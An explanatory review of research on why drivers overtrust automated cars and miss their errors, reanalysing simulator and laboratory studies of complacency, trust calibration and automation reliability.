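# Why drivers miss the errors of an automated car that has so far made none

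## What does it mean to overtrust a car that has made no mistakes?

Overtrust in automated driving means expecting more of a car's automation than it can do. The concern predates most of the systems now on sale. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint effort of industry, universities and government, agreed between 1996 and 2000 on a guideline that assistance systems should not make drivers overconfident. Drivers can come to overtrust a car because of an advertisement or a friend, or after watching it steer, brake and describe the traffic correctly for minutes or months. A driver who has seen no mistakes tends to check the car less, and may then miss its first error, explain it away, or see it clearly and do nothing.

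In a driving simulator in Denmark, Andersen, Köslich and colleagues (2017) had a computer voice describe the traffic to the person behind the wheel (*Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?*). The voice correctly described a junction and a pedestrian crossing the road. At the next junction there were five other cars, but for some of the drivers the voice reported two. Most of those drivers did nothing. Some had missed the mistake, while others had noticed it but left the car in charge.

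The experimenters saw that drivers did not brake, but too much trust in the car is only one possible reason.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Most later work on cars has adopted this definition. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the system on, leaving it on, or looking away because it is on. Lee and See take this distinction from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it.

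Whether trust is excessive depends on what the machine can do. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. They add that trust can also be coarse. When it has poor "resolution", a large difference in capability barely changes it. When it has low "specificity", the driver trusts all of the car's functions alike, so a driver whose car holds its lane well also trusts it to spot a stationary lorry.

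A driver cannot fully judge a car's capability from a clean record, because capability includes what the car would do in situations that have not come up yet. A car that misjudges one junction in a hundred, at random, has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through its first fifty junctions without an error. If it does, the driver will have seen nothing at those junctions to distinguish it from a car that never errs.

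Real errors are probably less random than that, so a long record without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a perspective article by researchers at several universities and BMW, argues for measuring a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered instead of hours or kilometres. By that measure, a driver who has watched a car follow wide motorway bends a thousand times is still a beginner. Inagaki's example of overtrust is a driver who reasons that the system will handle whatever comes next because it has handled every event so far. He describes how such a driver can be caught out by a traffic situation that looks like an earlier one but differs slightly.

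*Trust in automated vehicles* describes an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues that gives some direct evidence of how such an opinion forms. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust ratings rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell much. The drivers also forgot limits of the system that they did not encounter on the road. Trusting a device more as it keeps working is not a mistake in itself, but forgetting what it cannot do is closer to one.

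Inagaki distinguishes overtrust, a wrong judgement about the system, from overreliance, the wrong choice of action that follows from it. Complacency, a narrower term, means checking an automated system less than its real failure risk warrants, so that the operator misses failures or catches them late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, treat lack of attention to the automation as central to complacency, though researchers still disagree about how much checking is enough and whether the word is fair to the person it describes. Many authors use overtrust and complacency as synonyms, which is unfortunate because a person can have either without the other. One driver may think far too well of a car but watch it closely out of habit or fear of a fine, while another may think poorly of it but fail to watch it because a child is crying in the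 back.

So a driver's rating of six out of seven on a trust questionnaire is not enough to establish overtrust. The car may deserve a six, and judging that requires separate evidence of what the car can do. The rating also doesn't record what the driver did with hands, feet and eyes. Merritt and colleagues point out that other tasks can pull attention away from monitoring even when trust is low.

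People who readily trust machines may not be worse at catching their errors. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire intended to identify those prone to complacency, then had them monitor an automated task whose reliability stayed constant. According to Merritt and colleagues, most of the questionnaire's items ask about trust in various machines. Lee and See report that high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures and low scorers 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

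Merritt and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire with separate items about monitoring, and asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems while busy. Answers to the monitoring items predicted how often people said they would check moderately well (a correlation of 0.42 in magnitude), and improved on predictions from a general tendency to trust machines. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the study didn't observe anyone actually monitoring a system. Still, the results suggest that whether people trust a system and whether they think it needs watching are different questions.

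Trust ratings do carry some information about drivers' behaviour. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found a strong relationship between drivers' ratings and how often they glanced up to monitor the automation. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, found that drivers who overestimated their system also tended to monitor less and respond less well. But these are associations, and *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, still lists the relationship between trust and gaze as needing more research. A trust rating can be a reason to observe a driver's behaviour, but it can't replace that observation.

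### What the car leaves to the driver

How closely a driver should check the car depends on the kind of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere a competent person could. Nearly all the problems caused by an error-free record arise at Levels 2 and 3, where the car does much of the driving but a person is still the backup.

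At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time. The Department for Transport lists Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. The driver still supervises the car throughout, watching for hazards and responding to them. The standard requires this because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events. In its public chart, SAE International tells people using such features that they "must constantly supervise" them, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed.

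At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow stop-and-go traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must be ready to take over when the car issues a takeover request, which the standard calls a "request to intervene". The car should issue it early enough for the person to respond properly. The person should also react without a request if something else in the vehicle plainly breaks, such as a suspension part.

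A driver who spends twenty seconds reading a message is therefore neglecting the job at Level 2 but, by the standard's terms, doing nothing wrong at Level 3. Overtrust at Level 2 is the belief that the car will detect what the driver misses, while at Level 3 it is the belief that the car will always prompt the driver to take over when necessary. The levels describe the role that designers assign, whatever people actually do, and SAE International states that someone who stops watching the road while using a driver-support feature still has the role of driver. The Department for Transport's review found that Level 2 drivers were unsure how much control they had and tended to overestimate their systems in bad conditions and complex traffic.

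The problem with Level 2 automation was known long before anyone sold a car that had it. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, and that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. She cited no experiment for this claim, and many later researchers set out to test it.

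### Errors with and without a warning

The errors a driver has to catch also vary, and "automation failure" can refer to quite different things in different studies. In a silent failure, the system does the wrong thing, or nothing, while appearing active and giving no warning. For example, the car drifts towards a barrier with its steering symbol still lit. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Bainbridge advised designers that automatic systems "should fail obviously", since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

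An announced limit is a situation that the system cannot handle and hands back to the driver with a warning. Level 3 automation is supposed to give this warning every time. Announced limits are much easier for the driver than unannounced ones, or at least different, because the alarm alerts the driver to the problem. An experiment in which the car sounds a tone before each limit measures how well people respond to the tone, but provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed the problem themselves. If a Level 3 car failed without a warning, the driver might not be watching the road, because Level 3 allows them to look away.

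An information error is a false or missing statement by the car, spoken or displayed, about the traffic, itself or its plans. The Danish simulator produced one such error. The car may still be driving well when this happens, which makes the error harder for the driver to interpret than a swerve. If the car miscounts the vehicles at a junction, its sensors might have missed three of them, or only the spoken report might be wrong. Nothing has gone wrong on the road yet, and braking hard in the middle of a junction can itself be dangerous.

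### From looking to braking

Inagaki describes driving as a continuous process of perception, cognition, action selection and action implementation. Applied to catching a car's error, this process has four steps. First, the driver must pay attention, by watching the road or the display or listening to the car's voice. Second, the driver must notice that something is wrong. Third, the driver must understand that a human has to act because the car will not correct the error. Fourth, the driver must brake, steer or switch the system off in time to help.

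A clean record could lead drivers to miss an error at any of these points. Most simply, they might stop looking because they have never found anything wrong. They might keep looking but take in less, much as people proofreading a familiar page read what they expect to find. A driver could also see the hazard and assume that the car has seen it too, as it did every other time. Researchers call this an expectation mismatch, and it matters for design because a camera that tracks where drivers look would not detect it. Even a driver who understands the problem may wait a second or two for the car to correct itself, and at motorway speed the car travels about thirty metres each second.

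Studies rarely measure all four steps: attending, noticing, understanding and responding. An eye tracker records where drivers look, but doesn't directly show what they notice. To find that out, experimenters mostly have to ask, either during the drive, which may put drivers on the alert, or afterwards, when forgetting and embarrassment can affect the answers. Understanding is the hardest to measure, and researchers usually infer it from what drivers say or from whether they look at a hazard without moving their foot. Braking and steering are easy to time to a fraction of a second. That may be why researchers have often, as Merritt and colleagues note, treated a missed or slow response as complacency in its own right, using how drivers responded as evidence of whether they were attending.

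A tally of who braked does not distinguish a Danish driver who never took in the false count from one who heard it, knew it was wrong and decided that the car would manage. A louder voice might have helped the first driver but would not have helped the second.

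## What happened when a car with a clean record gave false information?

Andersen and colleagues interviewed their drivers after the simulated trip, so they report figures for both braking and noticing the false count. But the experiment was small, and it shows less about the effect of a clean record than its title, *Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?*, might suggest.

### The Danish experiment

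Seventy-three people took part, and the drive lasted one minute and 57 seconds. The car crossed a junction where humans controlled four of the six cars, slowed for a pedestrian, and then crossed a second junction along with five other self-driving cars. There, the cars synchronised their movements, so the participant's car passed the others without slowing down. The experimenters told participants they could take over at any point, and counted braking as taking over.

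Fifteen people made the trip without any commentary. The other 58 heard a synthetic voice give a running commentary on what the car was doing and why. They all heard the same commentary until the last junction, where the voice announced how many self-driving cars the system had registered. Fifteen heard the correct number, five, while 16 heard two and 27 heard zero. Andersen and colleagues expected people to overlook the smaller error and recognise only the larger one.

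Few participants intervened before the last junction. At the first junction, none of the 15 people in silent cars braked, and about two of the 58 in cars with a voice did. When the pedestrian crossed, about two of the 15 and seven of the 58 braked. The car was already slowing by then, often before the participants had seen the pedestrian, so they had little reason to intervene.

| Voice at the last junction | Drivers | Braked | Noticed the false report | Noticed but did not brake | Braked without noticing |
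|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voice | 15 | 8 | – | – | – |
| "Five cars" (correct) | 15 | 3 | – | – | – |
| "Two cars" (false) | 16 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| "No cars" (false) | 27 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |

I reconstructed the head counts in the table by finding the whole numbers that best fit the percentages Andersen and colleagues published. All but one fit to within a tenth of a percentage point. The exception is the silent group, where the published figure for braking is 54.33 per cent. No whole number out of 15 gives that percentage, and the closest, eight, gives 53.3 per cent, so the published figure is probably an error. The last column is the number of people who braked minus the number who noticed and braked.

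Drivers who heard "two cars" braked no more often than drivers who heard the truth. When the voice reported no cars when five were in view, about three-quarters of the drivers braked.

### Noticing the error and acting on it

Seven of the 16 people who heard "two cars" (44 per cent) noticed that it was wrong, as did 18 of the 27 who heard "no cars" (67 per cent). Andersen and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). A gap that large would turn up about one time in seven even if the size of the error had no effect on noticing. The smaller error may well be harder to notice, but this study doesn't show it. The groups were too small, since a study would need around seventy people in each to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

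The two groups differed much more in what people did after noticing the error. Five of the seven who caught the "two cars" error left the car in charge, compared with two of the 18 who caught the "no cars" error. The paper reports p = 0.001 for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.007 on the reconstructed counts, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. But the result depends on very few people. If two of those five had braked, the same test would give about 0.11.

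Nine of the 16 drivers who heard "two cars" missed the error, five noticed it and did nothing, and two noticed it and braked. Those five may have judged the error minor, since a car that registers two vehicles out of five is evidently detecting something. A car that reports an empty junction while driving into a full one might hit somebody, so it would make sense to brake for that error but not for a miscount. The experiment did not test whether drivers reasoned this way. Some of them said afterwards that they trusted the car's programming more than its voice.

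Braking was a poor indicator of whether a driver had noticed an error. Three of the 15 drivers who heard the correct number braked, although there was no error to notice. In the "no cars" group, four of the 20 who braked had not noticed that the report was false. These drivers must have braked for another reason, most likely because the car was heading into traffic at the junction without slowing down.

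The silent group supports this. Eight of its 15 members braked at the last junction, although nobody had told them anything false. That is a lower rate than in the "no cars" group, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.17 on the reconstructed counts). Perhaps the junction alarmed people, and the voice calmed them only if it mentioned some cars. The false "two cars" would then have reassured people much as the true "five cars" did, and some of the braking after "no cars" would be what drivers do at that junction when nothing reassures them. This can't be the whole explanation, because 18 people in the "no cars" group said they had noticed the error, and 16 of them braked.

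The number of people who seemed to notice the false report may be too high. The experimenters asked about it after the drive, and the paper does not print their questions. A person who has just watched five cars go by can work out during the interview that "two" was wrong, and may then remember having noticed at the time. Someone who braked out of fright might also decide afterward that the false report was the reason.

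It is also unclear whether braking was right. Andersen and colleagues say the drivers who caught the "no cars" error and took over acted correctly, but they also warn that a silent driver who braked suddenly there would probably have created a danger by forcing the car off its expected path. The car drove properly in every group, and only its report was wrong. A driver who hears "no cars" and sees five has good reason to step in, but the five drivers who heard "two cars", noticed the error and waited came to no harm. Calling their choice a mistake would require knowing how often a wrong count goes with bad driving, and neither the drivers nor the experimenters had figures on that.

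### How much of this was the clean record?

The clean record in this experiment was less than two minutes long and consisted of correct commentary at one junction and one pedestrian crossing. Everyone who heard a voice had this same record, as no group heard an earlier mistake or heard the voice for the first time at the last junction. The experiment therefore cannot show that the record caused anyone to miss the error. People might have missed a wrong number even in the first announcement, since it is easy not to take in a number read out by a synthetic voice while several cars are converging on you. Several participants blamed the car's earlier performance for their inattention, but testing that would have required a group with a different record, which some other experiments have included.

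The drivers who heard no commentary had watched the same faultless driving as everyone else, yet over half of them still braked. So a short spell of good driving was not enough to stop people from braking. The commentary seems to have made the difference, since only three of the 15 drivers with a correct voice braked. That comparison narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance; the paper's chart shows p = 0.053, and the reconstructed counts give almost the same figure. If the effect is real, drivers were responding to what the car was telling them at least as much as to its past driving.

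About 88 per cent of the participants were students, about 80 per cent were men, and about 80 per cent had experience of programming or robotics. It is hard to guess which way this biased the results. Such people may like machines and trust them readily, but they also know that a speech module can fail while the steering works, so they might notice an error and sensibly do nothing. The paper does not report how the experimenters assigned people to groups, or why the "no cars" group was nearly twice the size of the others.

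Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in a simulator is in danger. They also argue that if people miss errors after two minutes, one can hardly expect them to do better after a long drive. That seems likely, and it fits Bainbridge's claim about operators, but a two-minute drive can't confirm it.

### Missing signals and a ransom demand

A car can also mislead its driver by failing to display information. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, put 37 people in a moving-base simulator at Coventry University, where the car drove itself along a motorway at Level 3. Each person made three 12-minute trips in varying order. On one trip nothing went wrong. On another, the turn signals failed to appear on the central screen and the instrument panel while the car overtook. The researchers based this fault on a real case from 2021, when the US road safety regulator wrote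 to Tesla about screen failures that sometimes stopped the turn signals from working. On the remaining trip, while the car overtook, the central screen showed a message addressed to the driver by name, demanding £200 in Bitcoin to protect the driver's personal data. Neither fault affected the driving, and the car never prompted anyone to take over.

No driver took over on the trip without a fault. Six of 32 drivers took over after the turn signals vanished, and nine of 33 did after the ransom message (the remaining data were lost to software problems). The difference between the two faults was not significant.

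After each trip with a fault, drivers were asked whether they had noticed anything abnormal about the vehicle, according to *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022). *The notorious B.I.T* (2023), an eye-tracking paper from the same experiment, reports that most drivers had not noticed the faulty turn signals. Even among the six who took over, only one reported noticing. The other five must have had some other reason, so counting takeovers as detections would have been wrong in five of the six cases. This problem is worse here than with the four Danish drivers who braked without noticing.

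These drivers had a good excuse for missing the signals. The experimenters had given them a word-search puzzle on a clipboard and asked them to circle as many words as they could. Drivers may legitimately do this in a Level 3 car, so failing to notice that a small symbol was missing does not amount to complacency. A missing symbol also does nothing to attract attention, whereas a false number at least has to be spoken aloud.

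After the missing signals, 81 per cent of drivers let the car keep driving, as did 73 per cent after the ransom message. Payre and colleagues conclude that people trusted the automation despite a fault in the connected parts of the car. That argument doesn't work for the missing signals, because most of those drivers did not know there was a fault. It is more convincing for the ransom message, which was hard to overlook, and nearly half of the drivers looked at it for more than 12 seconds. But some said they could not tell whether the tablet or the driving system had been hacked, and others said it had not felt real. Drivers who were still trying to understand the message had not yet decided to trust the car.

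One driver took over after the ransom message and crashed about four seconds after it appeared. This was the only crash the researchers reported, and the car had been driving properly before the driver intervened. A single crash is weak evidence about the risk, but steering was also more erratic when drivers took over than when the car kept control. Drivers who saw a fault on the car's screen and let it keep driving may have responded more safely.

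The experiment offers only a little evidence about clean records. The order of the trips varied, so some drivers had already met one fault before they encountered the other. Within a trip, the fault came after either four minutes or ten, and in the ten-minute case the car had already overtaken another vehicle without error. *The notorious B.I.T* reports that this timing had no effect on where people looked. Six more minutes without a fault may be too few to matter, especially for people occupied with a puzzle.

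### Errors in what the car shows

Some cars now display what their sensors detect, and a driver can compare the display with the road. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, tested how people react when such a display is imperfect. They showed 216 people in the United States a video of a ride through the busy centre of Ulm, in Germany, and asked them to imagine sitting in an automated car. Coloured overlays marked the people, vehicles and signs that the car had supposedly detected. Icons above pedestrians showed predictions of whether they would cross, and arrows showed the predicted paths of other vehicles and the car's own planned path. Seven groups saw different combinations of these, and an eighth saw the plain video. Real computer-vision software produced the overlays and pedestrian icons,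 which flickered and were sometimes wrong.

People generally rated the car lower when they could see more of its workings. Those who saw the predictions rated its recognition of pedestrians 4.51 out of 7, compared with 5.65 among those who did not. They also rated its steering slightly lower (5.64 against 5.99), although the ride was identical. People who saw its planned path trusted the car less than those who did not (3.11 out of 5 against 3.54).

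Colley and colleagues conclude that people overtrust automated cars, because viewers gave higher ratings when the video hid the system's imperfect workings. They thought it unlikely that viewers of the plain video already had a realistic opinion, since participants reported only moderate interest in such cars, but this is a fairly weak reason. The overlay software did not drive the car. The researchers ran it on phone footage afterwards and drew the arrows by hand, so its mistakes don't show how well the car in the video could drive. Without knowing that, nobody can say that a rating of 5.65 was too high. Viewers also rated the video with predictions as more cluttered and more work to follow, and irritation may have lowered their ratings of the car. They had no brake pedal, and the researchers did not ask in the questionnaire whether they had noticed any particular mistake.

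*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, showed 50 people similar overlays in six eight-minute videos over three days. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, even though the overlays kept making mistakes. Ten of the 25 people who wrote comments complained that the overlays were wrong. One reported that the display had marked a statue as a person, and another that it had missed several people at a bus stop.

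Over those three days the car made no driving errors but was a poor source of information, and average trust in it still rose. People may come to tolerate a display they know is faulty because the car drives well. However, the study had no comparison group without overlays, so trust might have risen faster if the display had been accurate. The people who complained may also not be the ones whose trust rose.

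### Judging an explanation and catching an error

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, seems at first to contradict the Danish result. It found that people reacted strongly to false statements by a car, even when it drove perfectly. The 232 participants watched short simulated videos of an automated car dealing with hazards such as roadworks or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each scenario came in three versions with the same driving. In the first, the car's announcement was accurate. For example, it might say that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second, it gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, both were wrong, so the car might say that it was merging right for a cyclist while it was slowing for a pedestrian. Each participant saw nine scenarios in all three versions and rated the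 car after each of the 27 videos.

Mean ratings fell with each drop in the accuracy of the car's information. The last row of the table comes from a yes-or-no question. Kaufman and colleagues converted the answers to a ten-point scale, but the table shows them as a percentage.

| Rating after the video | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
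| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving dropped, since the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when the false announcement described something that would have caused a crash if the car had done it. Participants apparently treated a wrong explanation as evidence about the whole car. A Danish driver might have made much the same inference on hearing "no cars", but drivers who blamed the voice and trusted the programming made the opposite one.

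Yet these participants had a different task from a driver's. After every video the experimenters asked how satisfied they were with the explanation, so they knew to pay attention to it. Two-thirds of the videos contained an error, so they had learned to expect errors. They also saw each scenario three times with different explanations, which made it easier to notice when one mentioned a cyclist and another a pedestrian. They had nothing else to do, and they lost nothing by giving a low mark.

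A driver has none of this help, because nobody says which announcement to check. To catch an error unprompted, the driver has to compare every announcement with the road, including the long run of correct ones, and then decide within a second or two whether a mismatch is worth braking for. In the Danish simulator, 18 of the 43 people who heard a false count missed it, although the cars were in plain view. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that ordinary people can readily detect a car's false explanations because they know how driving works, and they probably can when someone asks them to.

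Saying that one would take over is also much easier than doing it. Even after accurate explanations, 63 per cent of the answers in Kaufman and colleagues' study favoured taking control, whereas three of the 15 Danish drivers who heard a correct report braked. The situations and the people differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that wide is a reason not to predict braking from questionnaires.

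Trust in automated vehicles also changed little after each participant had seen 18 wrong explanations, except that people felt they understood the cars' decisions less well. The study did not measure whether anyone would have noticed a single false explanation after a long run of true ones. To test that, an experimenter would have to include one without asking about explanations beforehand, and then record whether anyone spoke up or tried to brake.

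## What did the first laboratory experiments on reliable automation show?

The Danish experiment did not compare drivers with different records, but psychologists studying cockpit automation had made such a comparison more than twenty years earlier. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people ran a flight simulation on a desktop computer while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, which people had to catch themselves. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed the same than when it kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance, as Bainbridge had asserted ten years earlier.

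### A joystick, fuel pumps and four gauges

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once, each in its own window on a 14-inch screen. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. In another, they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle.

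Usually the automation caught the shift, a red light came on, and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. In a silent failure, the automation missed the shift and a green "OK" light stayed on. The person then had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key.

Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. The automation ran for the first 100 minutes, then caught no faults in the last 20. The table shows how many faults it left for the participant to catch during the first 100 minutes.

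| Group | Faults left to the person in ten minutes | Total over 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 2 of 16 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 7 of 16 | 70 |
| Alternating between the two | 2 or 7 of 16 | 45 |

The two constant subgroups together averaged 45 faults per person, the same as the alternating group, so the alternating group did not have more practice at catching them. Yet the alternating group's detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the first 40 minutes, while the constant group's stayed low. The difference was significant in every ten-minute block except the first. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not reach the alternating group's level. Both groups had caught most faults during practice, when they watched the gauges without automation.

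Some of the gap may have been luck. The alternating group was already somewhat ahead in the first ten minutes, before any change in reliability had made its experience different from the other group's. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size (p ≈ 0.11), but the small early lead does not explain why the gap then grew.

The instructions may have lowered detection in both groups by leading people to look at the gauges less. The experimenters told people to concentrate on the other two tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to catch what it missed. Both groups heard the same instructions, so these don't account for the difference between them. A Level 2 driver gets nearly the opposite instruction, to supervise constantly. There is also a separate dispute over whether a missed fault proves that a person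 monitored badly.

### Why steady reliability made people worse

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. It is less likely to harden if the automation keeps changing. The experimenters expected the groups to perform equally at first and then diverge, and they roughly did. But the published results cover which faults people caught and how well they flew, not what they believed about the automation, so the hardened view is an inference from the faults they missed.

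The constant group gives some evidence against the simpler explanation that people stay alert when they meet more failures. Those with the less reliable automation had to deal with seven faults every ten minutes, yet they did not differ significantly from those who had two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this surprising, but with only about six people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people working without it. Merritt and colleagues also summarise the 1993 result as showing the most complacency when reliability was both high and constant, whereas in the 1992 account constancy made a difference but the level of reliability did not.

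No participant in this experiment used automation with a clean record. Even the more reliable system failed once every five minutes on average, which would be intolerable in a car. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with automation that was 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but they had not tested any. The extrapolation is reasonable because a clean record is the most constant kind of reliability, but it goes far beyond the data.

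The automation's record may have looked better to the participants than it was. If a participant overlooked a fault, the computer corrected it after ten seconds and the pointer returned to the middle. Someone looking at the fuel tanks throughout would have had no reason to think that the automation had missed anything. Checking less therefore made the automation look more reliable, which could have encouraged people to check even less. The same could happen in an automated car, because many of its errors do no harm. A driver looking at a phone when the car drifts briefly over a lane marking may honestly report that the car has never made a mistake.

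### Watching one thing or three

In the second experiment of the 1993 study, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. So the faults were easy enough to see, and working with steady automation did not alone stop people from seeing them. People missed the faults when they had other things to do at the same time.

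The usual interpretation is that people shift their attention from the task the machine is doing to the tasks they must do by hand. Some eye-tracking evidence supports this. Merritt and colleagues describe studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked at the automated part of the screen less than people who caught them. But two other studies moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where it was harder not to look at it, and people still missed failures.

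If the alternating group caught more faults by giving the gauges more attention, its work on the other tasks should have suffered, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking or fuel management. They took this to mean that the group had not drawn attention away from those tasks. If so, the constant group had attention to spare and did not use it on the gauges. But the experiment may have missed a small decline in the alternating group's performance. In a companion experiment with the same tasks, people's fuel-management scores varied so much that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant.

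That companion experiment also helps to distinguish noticing a failure from being able to take over. Another 24 people worked in ten-minute blocks. In three of the four groups, the computer took over one of the three tasks for a block and then handed it back. People knew when they were getting the task back, and they then did it about as well as they had before. While the computer was in charge, it made small deliberate errors, such as letting the target drift slowly. People later reported only half of the errors in tracking, 40 per cent of those on the gauges and a quarter of those in fuel management. They had to remember the errors until the end of the block, so they probably noticed more than they reported.

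### A single failure, early or late

An operator who deals with dozens of failures in two hours is in a very different position from a driver whose car has never failed. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the driver's situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. For some people the failure came in the first ten minutes, and for others in the last ten, after at least twenty minutes without a fault. One group did the flight tasks at the same time, another watched only the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual watch-keeping task.

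When people did the flight tasks at the same time, more of them caught the early failure than the late one, as one would expect if a longer run without failures makes people check less. But they had also been working longer by the time of the late failure, and may have been tired or bored. Results from the simple watch-keeping task support that possibility, because people also did worse at it late in the session, with no other task to distract them, which is the kind of decline Bainbridge described.

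People who watched only the gauges caught the failure equally well early and late. They had worked as long and seen as clean a record as the people doing all three tasks, so neither time nor the record was enough on its own to make them miss the failure. Perhaps four moving gauges were interesting enough to hold their attention for half an hour, while the simple task was too dull and the three tasks together were too demanding. Molloy and Parasuraman's results fit this explanation, but they do not show how interested anyone was.

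This is an early version of what is now called the first-failure effect, an especially poor response to the first failure after a period of perfect performance. Averaging the results of many failures can hide the effect, because people often do better once they have seen the automation fail. But an experiment with only one failure can't show that the response to it is especially poor, because that requires a comparison with a later failure or with another group that has already seen one.

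### Experts, practice and instructions

Most of the people in such experiments were new to the task. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if the problem comes from how people divide their attention. A person who spends more hours with a machine that works gets better at the other tasks but has few chances to catch the machine making an error.

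The review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid when making a decision. They may fail to act because the aid did not prompt them, or act wrongly because it gave bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Their conclusion about complacency covers only simple practice. Saying "cannot" seems too strong in both cases. A review can show that the training tried so far did not work, but other kinds, such as letting people experience failures during training, need separate tests.

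People may also differ more than an average suggests. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, recommend designing for the individual operator and measuring that person's state in several ways in real time.

### How much of the task the machine does

A machine's reliability is how often it does its job correctly, while its degree of automation is how much of a task it does. A blind-spot light that only signals another vehicle can be more or less reliable than a system that changes lanes by itself. Reliability and degree of automation are easy to confuse because a car that does more of the driving often seems like a better car.

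Later research on the degree of automation described a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that a taller tree falls farther. The more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends this claim, which rests on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For the meta-analysis, they ranked the systems within each experiment by how much each one did, from gathering information, through interpreting it and choosing an action, to carrying the action out. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

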